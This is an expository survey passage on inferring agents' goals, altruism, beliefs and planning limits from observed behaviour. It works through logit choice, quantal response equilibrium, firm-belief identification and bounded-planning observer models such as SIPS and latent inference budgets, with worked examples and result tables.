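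Both models assume that the agent's mistakes fade or follow the Boltzmann pattern. If the cake-eater really wants to go without cake, her average loss never shrinks, so she is not a no-regret learner. An observer who assumed she was one could not detect the error from her record, and would give her cake every afternoon if he used the method of repeating her last choice.

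## What behaviour in games can reveal

Suppose a woman can pay 2 to give a partner 4, and over many rounds she does so 30% of the time. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model, which economists call logit choice, can explain this in two quite different ways. She may be selfish. Giving is then a mistake that costs her 2, and at a temperature of 2.36 she makes it 30% of the time. Or she may count each unit that her partner gains as worth 0.3 to herself. Giving is then worth 0.3 × 4 − 2 = −0.8 to her, a smaller mistake, and a lower temperature of 0.94 produces the same 30%. Many other combinations fit as well. Her odds of giving are 3 to 7, and this tells the observer only that

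(2 − 4w) / τ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

where w is the weight she puts on her partner's gain. Every weight below one half has a temperature that satisfies the equation.

The observer could tell these players apart by watching them play a different game, but not by watching more rounds of the same one. Suppose the partner's gain rises to 8 while the cost stays at 2. A selfish player still loses 2 by giving, so she continues to give 30% of the time. For the player with a weight of 0.3, giving is now worth 0.3 × 8 − 2 = 0.4, and she gives about 60% of the time. With giving rates from both games, the observer has two equations and can solve for the two unknowns.

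The test assumes that her temperature and her concern for her partner are the same in both games. If her rate of giving rises to 45% in the second game and her temperature has not changed, then her temperature is 1.34 and the weight she puts on her partner's gain is 0.22. But she could instead be selfish and have become much less careful, with a temperature that rose from 2.36 to about 10. A rise to 60% would rule that out because, as at the locked door, noise alone cannot make her choose the worse action more often than the better one. The test also assumes that her concern grows with her partner's gain. If she instead values the act of giving at 1.2 however much her partner receives, then at a temperature of 0.94 she gives 30% of the time in both games, and the observer mistakes her for a selfish player.

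### Payoffs, temperature and scale

The calculation also assumed that each unit of the woman's own money was worth exactly 1 to her. If each unit were worth 10, and her temperature were ten times as high, she would behave the same in both games. As with a single agent, only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the choice probabilities. In a quantal response equilibrium, multiplying every player's payoffs and temperature by the same number leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell careless players with a lot at stake from careful players with little at stake.

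*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proposes a way to estimate both payoffs and temperature in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Earlier methods of this kind assumed the temperature was known. In a penalty kick, for example, a striker shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right. The striker gains θ₁ if the keeper goes the wrong way, and θ₂ for shooting to the left, his stronger side. The observer wants to estimate θ₁, θ₂ and the players' shared temperature τ.

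Finding the equilibrium of a game is usually hard, but the observer can skip that step because the record already shows how often each player goes each way. As with a single agent, the difference in value between two actions is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so each player supplies an equation that is linear in the payoffs. If the striker shoots left with probability p and the keeper dives left with probability q, the two equations are

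θ₂ + θ₁ × (1 − 2q) = τ × ln(p / (1 − p))

θ₁ × (2p − 1) = τ × ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose the striker and keeper both go left 60% of the time. Both logarithms are then 0.405. The keeper's equation gives θ₁ = 2.03τ, and the striker's gives θ₂ = 0.81τ. Beating the keeper therefore matters 2.5 times as much as shooting to the left, but the equations do not determine τ.

Virk and colleagues settle the temperature by assuming a known length for the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), usually 1. Nothing in the record of penalties favours 1 over any other number, but the choice affects what the observer expects once someone adds an incentive of known size. Suppose the club secretly pays the striker a bonus worth 1 to him for every shot to the left, while the keeper still dives left 60% of the time.

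| Assumed length | θ₁ (beating the keeper) | θ₂ (shooting left) | Temperature | Predicted shots to the left with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 93% |
| 5 | 4.64 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 70% |

Paying the bonus and watching the striker would let the observer measure the length instead of assuming it, just as the cost of 2 sets the scale in the giving game. The observer would still have to know what the bonus is worth to the striker, and that it does not change how carefully he chooses.

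Even with the length fixed, the payoffs and temperature are identifiable only under two conditions. The rank condition requires at least as many independent constraints in the equations as there are weights. With two players who have 10 actions each, there are 18 equations but 100 entries in the payoff table, so the observer can use at most 18 weights to describe the payoffs. The non-uniformity condition requires that the players do not choose all their actions equally often. If the striker and the keeper each went left half the time, both logarithms would be zero and the temperature would drop out of the equations. When the rank condition fails, Virk and colleagues construct a set that, with high probability, contains every combination of payoffs and temperature consistent with the record, if the observer knows an upper limit on the temperature.

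Any method of this kind must restrict the payoffs in some way. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that if every outcome has a payoff of zero, any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. This is the same problem as the zero reward in the previous section. Logit choice at least rules out all-zero payoffs whenever players choose some actions more often than others, since players with all-zero payoffs would choose uniformly.

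Real records contain sampling error, so the equations will not hold exactly. Virk and colleagues' estimator counts how often each player took each action, then uses least squares to find the list of weight-to-temperature ratios that best fits the equations. It divides the assumed length of the weight vector by the length of this list to get the temperature, then multiplies the list by the temperature to get the weights. In the penalty example, the list is (2.03, 0.81), which has length 2.18, so an assumed length of 1 gives a temperature of 1 / 2.18 = 0.46. The errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of plays observed, so four times as many plays halve them. This guarantee requires every action to have some minimum probability, because the logarithms magnify small errors for rarer actions, as they did for the woman with the shellfish allergy.

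The method performed well in simulations, but one comparison with an earlier method is less impressive than it looks. In games with 10 actions per player, five weights and a true temperature of 2, its average error in the weights was 0.12 after 10,000 plays. The earlier method had an error of 0.14 when it used the true temperature, 0.50 when it assumed half the true value and 1.04 when it assumed double. Virk and colleagues conclude that an observer can do nearly as well without knowing the temperature. But their method used the true length of the weight vector, which fixes the scale just as the true temperature does. The earlier method's large errors are also almost entirely errors of scale, since halving a vector of length 1 gives an error of 0.5 and doubling it gives an error of 1.

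Virk and colleagues simulated games in which the true length was 5, then assumed lengths from a tenth of that to ten times that. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the assumed length, but the proportions among the weights stayed accurate. An observer who only wants to know which features matter more to the players can therefore guess the length.

This depends on the players sharing one temperature. If the keeper's is twice the striker's, the same 60% rates imply that beating the keeper matters 3.3 times as much as shooting left, not 2.5 times. Real players' temperatures may well differ. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) cites an experiment from 2000 in which a shared temperature did not fit play in asymmetric two-by-two games, so the experimenters proposed separate ones.

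Virk and colleagues also extend their method to games with several steps. In these games, the assumed length applies to the long-run values of actions, not to the immediate rewards. Their guarantee requires the observer to know how actions change the situation, but in simulation the method did about as well when it estimated this from the same record.

### Errors that can fit any behaviour

Logit choice is a special case of a more general model. In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which a player misjudges the payoff of each action by a random error that averages zero, then takes the action that looks best. If the errors are independent and all follow the same bell-like extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula.

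Haile and colleagues prove that without such assumptions the model can fit any behaviour in any single game exactly, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. In the giving game, a selfish logit player cannot give 60% of the time at any temperature, but a selfish player with other errors can. Suppose she overestimates the value of giving by 3 in 60% of the rounds and underestimates it by 4.5 in the other 40%. Her errors average zero, because 0.6 × 3 = 0.4 × 4.5. Whenever she overestimates, giving appears to be worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she gives. Requiring the errors for both actions to follow the same distribution would not rule out this behaviour, because the errors could still be correlated, with the error for giving usually 3 above the error for keeping.

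If the observer does not know the payoffs, a record of one game contains no information about them, however long it is. This holds even when the players have correct beliefs about each other and errors that average zero, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allowed any planner. Haile and colleagues add that the result matters little for laboratory studies of how well the model fits, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. It matters more for an observer who wants to infer how altruistic the players are, because the experimenter sets only the monetary payoffs.

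Haile and colleagues criticise what researchers infer from a good fit, and do not consider this flexibility a flaw in quantal response equilibrium. In 2004, the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong had written that the model "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash" and should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. But if researchers can choose the errors freely, the model can explain any deviation. The logit version is usually much stricter. For a player with three actions, it generally confines the possible choice probabilities to a curve or a few curves. But even the logit version can sometimes fit a wide range of behaviour. In one of McKelvey and Palfrey's games, each player had one action so unattractive that noisy players would almost never take it. With different temperatures, the model could produce almost any division between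 the other two actions, provided that the better one was at least as common.

Several games together are more informative if the distribution of errors is the same in all of them, an assumption that Haile and colleagues call invariance. The observer works out how much the expected payoff of each action changed from one game to the next, relative to the player's average, and ranks the actions from most to least improved. Wherever the observer divides this list, the total probability of the actions above the line cannot fall. In the giving game, invariance means that a selfish player must give at the same rate when only her partner's gain changes, whatever the distribution of her errors. A rise to 45% would therefore rule out selfishness, and the observer would need the logit formula only to estimate how much she cares about her partner. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy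 and Shum, 2019) develops a similar statistical test. For two games, it requires choices to shift, on balance, towards the actions whose expected payoffs rose.

Haile and colleagues collect mixed evidence for invariance. In a 1999 study of the traveller's dilemma, where two people claim compensation and the lower claimant earns a bonus, a single distribution of errors explained behaviour under different payoffs. But a formal test on auctions in 2002 rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer and colleagues found that a fixed distribution did poorly across the games they analysed. Other experimenters found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. If we compare the woman's early rounds at one payoff with her later rounds at another, we could therefore confuse the effects of practice with altruism.

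Larger stakes may also bring larger errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, observe that people are unlikely to misjudge a decision about pennies by 25 cents, but may easily do so when hundreds of dollars are involved. They describe an alternative to logit choice in which the probability of an action is proportional to its payoff raised to the power 1/μ, where μ measures the noise and all payoffs are positive. If μ stays the same, multiplying every payoff by 10 does not change the choice probabilities. This model fitted laboratory choices better when payoffs ranged from a few dollars to several hundred. However, an observer still cannot separate the noise from how steeply the player's satisfaction rises with money. A player with payoffs of 2 and 4 and μ = 1 takes the better action two thirds of the time, and so does one with payoffs of 4 and 16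 and μ = 2.

### Regular quantal response

Haile and colleagues had circulated their result since 2003, and Goeree and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper partly in reply. They accept the theorem and give similar examples of rigged errors. Their proposal is to restrict how players respond to payoffs, without deriving the response from a distribution of errors. A regular quantal response has four properties:

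- Interiority: every action has some chance of being chosen.
- Continuity: small changes in expected payoffs do not cause jumps in the choice probabilities.
- Responsiveness: if the expected payoff of an action rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses it more often.
- Monotonicity: the player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

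Monotonicity excludes the selfish player who gives 60% of the time, and it can exclude much more in a game with two active players. Goeree and colleagues take matching pennies and raise the first player's prize for a match on heads from 1 to 9. If she showed heads less than half the time, heads would be the better choice for her opponent, who would then show it at least half the time. But that would make heads much the better choice for her too, so she would have to show it more than half the time, a contradiction. By similar reasoning, they find that she must show heads at least half the time and her opponent must show it between one sixth and one half of the time. These limits exclude five sixths of all possible combinations of the two frequencies.

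An observer who does not know the prize can use the same reasoning to set a lower limit on it. Suppose the first player shows heads 70% of the time and the second 30%. Monotonicity then requires heads to be worth more to the first player than tails, which is true only if her prize exceeds 3.67. Above that limit, the prize again trades off against temperature. With logit choice, a prize of 5 fits if her temperature is 0.47, and a prize of 9 fits if it is 1.89. An observer who assumed perfect play would infer a prize of exactly 3.67 from her opponent's behaviour, but could not explain why she shows heads 70% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium she shows heads half the time whatever the prize, because that leaves her opponent indifferent. Regular quantal response predicts that she shows heads more often as the prize grows, and people in laboratory versions of the game do.

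Goeree and colleagues show that monotonicity can fail even with ordinary-looking errors. Suppose a diner knows two dishes well and slightly prefers one of them, while a third is usually worse but she can't be sure how good it will be. She will almost never order the second-best dish, because the best one nearly always looks better, but she will sometimes gamble on the third. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this in games. The failures described earlier are more troublesome. The woman who overlooks the lock takes the worse route most of the time, and the cake-eater gives in every afternoon. Assuming monotonicity means deciding in advance that what a player does most often is what serves her best, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

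The assumption has nonetheless become standard. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define quantal response equilibrium by continuity, monotonicity and a positive probability for every action. They also give each player a degree of risk aversion, which an observer would have to infer along with the payoffs and the noise. Haile and colleagues mention a 2003 study of asymmetric matching pennies by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey in which risk aversion mattered. Independent, identically distributed errors could explain the play only once the model included it, so changing the players' assumed preferences fixed what had looked like a fault in the model of their errors.

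### Beliefs about other players

So far the players have known how often the others take each action. Suppose now that the partner in the giving game can return the whole gift, and that the woman is selfish but expects to get it back 30% of the time. Paying 2 to give 4 is then worth 0.3 × 4 − 2 = −0.8 to her, and paying 2 to give 8 is worth 0.4. At a temperature of 0.94 she gives 30% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, the same rates as the altruist who expects nothing back.

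An observer could try to tell whether the player gives out of altruism or optimism by checking how often partners really return the gift. If they do so 10% of the time, and the observer assumes that she knows this, her behaviour implies a weight of 0.22 on her partner's gain. In fact she places no weight on it and gives because she overestimates how often partners return the gift. The observer mistakes her optimism for altruism by assuming that her beliefs are correct, as quantal response equilibrium does.

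Some models keep the noise but relax the assumption that players' beliefs about one another are correct. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, describe players who respond noisily to their own payoffs and systematically underestimate how strongly others respond to theirs. A special case is the cognitive hierarchy model, which is related to level-k reasoning and in which each player believes that everyone else reasons fewer steps ahead. Such models help only if people's beliefs are wrong in the way the model specifies.

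Economists who study competing firms can infer the firms' beliefs without specifying how those beliefs go wrong. *Identification and estimation of dynamic games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2012) relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects one player's payoffs but has no direct effect on the other's. If the second player's behaviour changes with that variable, what it expects the first player to do must have changed. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) lists candidates for this variable, including a firm's input prices, its productivity and whether it already operates in the market.

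Suppose a coffee chain is deciding whether to open a shop in each of many towns, and a rival is doing the same. The rival finds it cheaper to open near its existing shops, but their location does not affect the chain's own profits. In units of the chain's temperature, its log-odds of opening are

B × (value if the rival opens) + (1 − B) × (value if the rival stays out)

where B is the probability that the chain gives to the rival's opening. In any one town the observer has a single equation with three unknowns. The exclusion restriction links the towns, because the two values are the same in all of them and only B changes.

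| Distance from the rival's shops | Rival opens | Chain opens | Chain's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 35% | −0.6 |
| Middling | 60% | 45% | −0.2 |
| Far | 20% | 50% | 0 |

If the chain's beliefs were correct everywhere, its log-odds of opening would change linearly with the rival's true rate of opening. Between the near and middling towns, the rival's rate falls by 20 points and the chain's log-odds rise by 0.4. The rival's rate falls by another 40 points in the far towns, so the log-odds should rise by 0.8, to 0.6, and the chain should open in 65% of those towns. It opens in only half of them, so some of its beliefs are wrong, but this comparison alone cannot show which ones.

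To find out, the observer needs to know the chain's beliefs in at least two kinds of town, either by asking its managers or by assuming that their beliefs there are correct. If the managers are right about the near and middling towns, solving the two equations gives a new shop a value of 1 when the rival stays out and −1 when the rival opens. In the far towns, log-odds of 0 then imply that B is 50%, but the true figure is 20%. The chain stays out of good towns because it overestimates the competition. An observer who assumed correct beliefs and looked only at the far towns would conclude that shops there are less profitable than they are.

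Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied this approach to retail chains that open stores over several years, in an industry Aguirregabiria describes as British fast food in its early years. They assumed that a firm's profit depends directly on its own network in the previous year, which affects the cost of adding stores, but not on its competitor's network in that year. They also assumed that firms have correct beliefs about markets close to the competitor's network, and left beliefs about more distant markets unrestricted. They found significant evidence of biased beliefs. Aguirregabiria cites other studies that found biased beliefs after deregulation or in new markets, including American telecommunications and electricity in Britain and Texas. Firms had little experience of their competitors in these settings, so mistaken beliefs are a plausible explanation for their behaviour.

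The method attributes to beliefs any behaviour that the payoffs do not explain. In Aguirregabiria's model, a firm always takes the most profitable action given what it expects, and its choices look random only because it has private information about its costs or demand. A chain that correctly predicted the competition but miscalculated its effect on sales would therefore appear to have a mistaken belief about its rival. The method also works only if beliefs vary with the excluded variable. A level-1 chain, which expects its rival to choose at random everywhere, would open equally often in all three kinds of town, so its behaviour would not show how much competition hurts it.

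Exclusion restrictions are harder to find when people care about each other. Charging the partner in the giving game a fee for returning the gift would make a return less likely without changing what a selfish giver gets back. But an altruistic giver would care that the fee hurts her partner, so the fee would affect her payoffs directly and the restriction would fail. Aguirregabiria reports that he and Erhao Xie have designed an experiment that creates a valid restriction even for players who care about what others receive.

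## Simulation tests of models with limited planning

The firms in Aguirregabiria's model could be wrong about a rival, but they always reasoned correctly from their beliefs. An observer who suspects that an agent stops thinking too early needs a model of limited planning. Researchers have mostly tested such models in simulation, where the programmer sets the agent's goal and limits and can therefore check the observer's answers. However, many of these tests use the same model to generate the behaviour and to interpret it.

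### An agent that plans a little and then acts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer model, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes that an agent alternates between planning and acting. The agent searches for a plan until its search budget runs out, then follows that plan without further planning until the plan ends or the agent reaches a state the plan did not cover. It then searches again from its current state.

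The budget is the number of states the search may examine. The agent draws a new budget each time it plans, from a negative binomial distribution. In the main tests, the search receives a signal to stop with probability 0.05 after each state, and it ends at the second signal. The chance of a budget of n states is then

P(n) = (n + 1) × 0.05² × 0.95ⁿ

The average budget is 38 states, and the most likely is 18 or 19. About one in ten searches ends before covering 10 states, and about one in thirty goes beyond 100. This distribution reflects the idea that people rarely make very long plans, which take too much effort, or very short ones, which don't help much. If the first signal ended the search, the most likely budget would be zero.

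The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. For each state s it could examine next, A* adds the cost of getting there to a heuristic estimate of the distance still to go. It then examines the state with the lowest total, f(s). The noisy version picks a state at random, with probabilities

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

The noise parameter γ works like a temperature on the agent's planning, not its actions. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state whose total is one step shorter than another's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be selected next, so the noise does little more than break ties. Most of the agent's mistakes therefore come from the budget and the heuristic. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the route to the last state it selected.

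This agent can overlook a lock if its search budget is small. Suppose the woman at the door estimates distances as if every door were open. Each step towards the door then looks like progress, and her search ends before it reaches the lock. With a larger budget, the search would reach the lock and she would realise that she had to go back for the key.

### How the observer keeps up

To infer the agent's goal, the observer has to average over every goal, budget and partial plan that could explain the moves, and there are too many to list. SIPS approximates this average with a particle filter, a collection of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a plan that the agent might be following. After each move, the observer compares the agent's position with the position each particle predicted, and reduces the weight of particles that were wrong. In the tests, a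 particle whose prediction is off by one square keeps about a three-thousandth of its weight. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

The method saves computation because a particle's plan usually covers several moves, so the observer reruns the planner only for particles whose plans have run out or no longer apply. In contrast, an observer using the ordinary Boltzmann model has to calculate the value of the actions in every state, for every possible goal, before the agent makes its first move.

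A particle filter can also lose the true goal. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer duplicates them and drops the light ones, and a goal lost this way cannot return by itself. SIPS has an optional repair step, called rejuvenation, that either proposes goals close to the agent's current position or rewrites a particle's plan from about the point where it diverged from the agent's actual path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed this step for badly flawed plans but left it out of their large accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

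### A plan that fails

In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems: red, yellow or blue. Each key is used up when it opens a door, so the agent can make a mistake that it cannot undo. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and must first collect two keys at the bottom of the maze to reach it.

The agent begins by picking up a different key. SIPS's inference is still uncertain among the three gems, since the key could help the agent reach any of them. The agent then walks past the door to the red gem, and SIPS rules red out. At step 19 the agent ignores the two keys at the bottom and turns towards the first door on the way to the blue gem, and blue becomes the most likely goal. At step 21 it uses its only key on that door. The blue gem is now out of reach, but SIPS still infers that the agent wants it.

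SIPS can do this because the agent it models could make the same mistake. The heuristic in this example measures distance through the maze as if there were no doors. A detour to the bottom keys leads away from the gem, so the search tends to use its budget on squares closer to the gem.

The Boltzmann observer gets the same episode wrong. Early on, it assigns the highest probability to the red gem, because it discounts distant rewards and so predicts more purposeful movement towards near goals than far ones. The red gem remains the most probable goal after the agent has wasted the key. The probabilities then stop changing, because no goal is reachable and every move is equally likely under every goal.

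Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared both observers with human judgements in a small pilot. Viewers watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, and rated the three gems every six steps. Across all paths, the average human rating correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer. On a path where the agent turned back for a forgotten key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The Boltzmann observer's estimates changed slowly there because its model includes random action noise, which makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps. The paper's main text reports eight viewers and the supplement five, and the researchers chose the paths to show notable mistakes. A later study with the same planner and many more viewers is a better test of the resemblance to human judgements.

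### Accuracy and running time

The larger comparison covered four tasks. A taxi carries a passenger across a grid, an agent collects a gem, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and a hacker attacks a set of servers in one of 20 ways. The baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes the Boltzmann model's action values for each goal by repeatedly updating a sample of states, then applies Bayes' rule. The ordinary version samples from the whole task. The "oracle" version samples only states that appear in the test paths, so it requires those paths in advance, which would be impossible when watching a real agent.

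The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path, and the average computing time per move.

| Task | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block Words | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

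The ordinary Boltzmann observer does no better than guessing on the gems and the servers because 250,000 updates are too few for tasks with about 10⁵ or 10³⁰ states. The oracle column is therefore a fairer test of the Boltzmann assumption. By this stage of the path, the oracle is ahead of SIPS on every task. Earlier, after a quarter of the path, SIPS leads the oracle on every task except the servers.

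SIPS also gives the true goal a higher probability than the oracle does on every task except the taxi, for instance 0.90 against 0.45 for the blocks. Part of this gap comes from the Boltzmann observer's settings, which were a temperature of 1, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. With these settings, a modelled agent ten steps from a gem is only about 1.1 times as likely to step towards it as to step away, so each move provides little evidence about the goal, whatever the observer assumes about planning.

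The supplement adds a stronger baseline, plan recognition as planning. It assumes that a plan's probability falls exponentially with the number of steps beyond the shortest plan, which applies the Boltzmann assumption to whole plans instead of single actions. On the paths with mistakes, it identified the correct gem 83% of the time after three quarters of the path, and it was always right on the other three tasks. SIPS was right 70% of the time on the gem task and between 67% and 97% of the time on the others. Plan recognition as planning needed up to 30 times as much computation per step, and it cannot handle a failure like the wasted key because it assumes that the agent can still reach its goal. But most of the test tasks do not allow such failures.

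### Agents built from the observer's own model

The result is more surprising because SIPS's own model of the agent generated the paths with mistakes, using the same budget, noise and heuristic that SIPS assumed. A model of noisy plans still recognised these agents' goals more often than SIPS did. With unlimited computation, no observer could do better on average than one using the true model, but SIPS had only 10 particles per goal and no rejuvenation. Its scores on the servers suggest that it gave the true goal nearly all the probability in four fifths of the flawed attacks and almost none in the rest, as would happen if its particle filter had dropped the right guess in those cases.

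Tests like this can show that an observer's approximations work, and that agents with different goals behave differently enough for the observer to tell them apart. An observer that fails such a test is unlikely to infer real people's goals correctly. But passing does not show that people plan like the simulated agent. The observer considers only the kind of planner that the programmer used, so these tests leave out Armstrong and Mindermann's alternative explanations, such as the anti-greedy planner.

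Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tested SIPS on agents that differed from its assumptions. They describe it as relatively robust, and attribute part of the drop in accuracy to some agents behaving very randomly. Data in their supplement allow a check on this explanation for the gems. When the observer had the correct budget, it identified the goal 73% of the time, whether the agents' average budget was 8 states or 38. Wrongly assuming a budget of 38 for the agents with 8 reduced its accuracy to 53%.

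A wrong assumption about the heuristic can reduce accuracy even more. In Block Words, some agents used a fairly good estimate of how many moves remained. An observer who assumed that estimate named the right word 77% of the time, compared with 33% for an observer who assumed that the agents merely counted unfinished parts of the goal. For the locked door, what the woman takes to be progress may therefore matter more than how long she thinks. An agent that fails to notice part of the scene has a different kind of limit, a bias of attention.

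In the most useful of these tests, five people each played 15 rounds of both games with goals the researchers assigned. SIPS identified the goal 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the blocks, so it works on people as well as on the agents it simulates. However, the program saved a person's moves only after they reached the goal, so the test seems to have left out the failures that SIPS was designed to explain.

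### A budget or a temperature

SIPS requires the distribution of budgets in advance. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) describe an observer who learns this distribution from behaviour, along with the agent's goals. They argue for using a budget because a temperature cannot explain a certain kind of mistake.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a maze where walking carries no penalty. A blue star worth 4 lies three steps to the right, and an orange star worth 5 lies somewhere to the left. One kind of agent follows the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1. Another kind searches four steps ahead and goes to the best star it finds.

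| Situation | Temperature of 1 | Budget of 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orange star 3 steps away | Orange 73% of the time | Always orange |
| Orange star 6 steps away | Orange 73% of the time | Always blue |
| 6 steps away, both stars worth twice as much | Orange 88% of the time | Always blue |
| 6 steps away, with a sign showing where it is | Orange 73% of the time | Always orange |

A noisy agent makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, regardless of how difficult the search is. An agent with a fixed budget makes more mistakes when the search is harder, and the stakes have no effect. It also repeats the same mistake whenever it returns to a junction, while the noisy agent makes the mistake only some of the time. The contrast is less sharp if the budget varies. An agent whose budget is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10 finds the distant orange star half the time, so its choices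 at that junction alone would look random.

An observer who sees only the second situation could also conclude that the agent prefers blue. Moving the orange star closer would correct that mistake, but it would not rule out impatience. An agent that searches the whole maze but discounts by 0.9 per step values the orange star at 3.6 from three steps away and at 2.7 from six. It values the blue star at 2.9 in both cases, so it switches from orange to blue, like the agent with the short budget. Only the sign distinguishes the two agents, because the impatient one already knows the information on it. A helper should therefore put up a sign for the agent with the short budget and not intervene when the agent is impatient.

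In the latent inference budget model, "latent" means that the observer never sees the budget directly. The agent draws a budget β at each step, and the observer averages over the possibilities:

P(action | situation) = Σ P(β | agent) × P(action | situation, reward, β)

The observer then looks for the reward function and budget distribution that together make the recorded actions most likely. Several agents can share a reward function, such as one for winning at chess, while each has its own budget distribution.

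Jacob and colleagues avoid running the planner separately for every budget in this sum by using anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point with the best answer so far. Separate runs for budgets of 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 steps. A single run of 20 steps produces all 20 answers along the way, so the observer only has to record them.

### Routes, colours and chess

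Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents walked through mazes with five exits of different value, with a planning budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The second used records of 948 games in which a speaker describes one of three colour patches and a listener must identify it. The budget in this task is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a budget of zero calls a purple patch "purple", while a speaker with a budget of one notices that another patch is also purplish and may say "blue" to prevent a mix-up. In the third task, the model predicted human chess moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations, searching the promising ones most. The budget is the number of positions explored.

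The table compares the accuracy of the inferred budget with that of a rival model that infers a different parameter. This parameter is a temperature in the mazes and colour games. In chess, it sets how much the search relies on the moves people usually play rather than on its own evaluations.

| Task | Source of the behaviour | Rival model | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze | The model itself | 20% | 44% |
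| Intended colour, players grouped by success | People | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Intended colour, rounds grouped by difficulty | People | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next chess move, players grouped by rating | People | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The budget model leads by 24 points on data it generated, but its best lead on human behaviour is just over half a point, for chess moves grouped by the time allowed. Even the maze result is less impressive than it looks, because the rival scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four directions. In the colour task, a model with no reasoning about the other player reached 83.3%, which left little room for improvement.

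The inferred budgets are more informative than the accuracy figures. In the mazes, the model recovered the five agents' search depths almost perfectly, while the inferred temperatures hardly differed between the agent that looked 1 step ahead and the one that looked 20. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the model's remaining errors came entirely from misestimating the exits' rewards. If so, it inferred the agents' limits more accurately than their goals, even though it was given the form of their heuristic. The paper does not report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones.

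In the colour games, the model inferred that speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds. It described the least successful of six groups of players as purely literal and the more successful groups as a mixture. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. Jacob and colleagues show the link with skill as a trend in a graph and give no correlation coefficient.

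This trend does not prove that stronger players search further. The model evaluates positions the same way for every player, using values learned from about 6 million human moves. If a strong player recognises a good move without searching, the model can account for it only by a longer search. The link with the time limit is better evidence, because extra time lets a player search further without adding experience, though different people may choose fast and slow games. Chess also does not test goal inference, because the observer already knows that both players want to win.

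### Foresight that changes with the situation

The chess model can assign different budgets to fast and slow games, but it does not learn which positions make a player look further ahead. A driver might plan several seconds ahead on an empty road but only a moment ahead when a car pulls out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers a depth of foresight that can change from one moment to the next.

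The data are records of people playing two simulated road games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. For each person, the method learns one reward function and four policies that differ in how far ahead they add up that reward. The four depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrians and range from 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the drivers. A separate component, the router, then assigns a probability to each policy in each situation to match the person's actions as closely as possible.

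The researchers kept 8 of the 40 street layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The table shows how often the person took the action that each model predicted as most likely in these test cases.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
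| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

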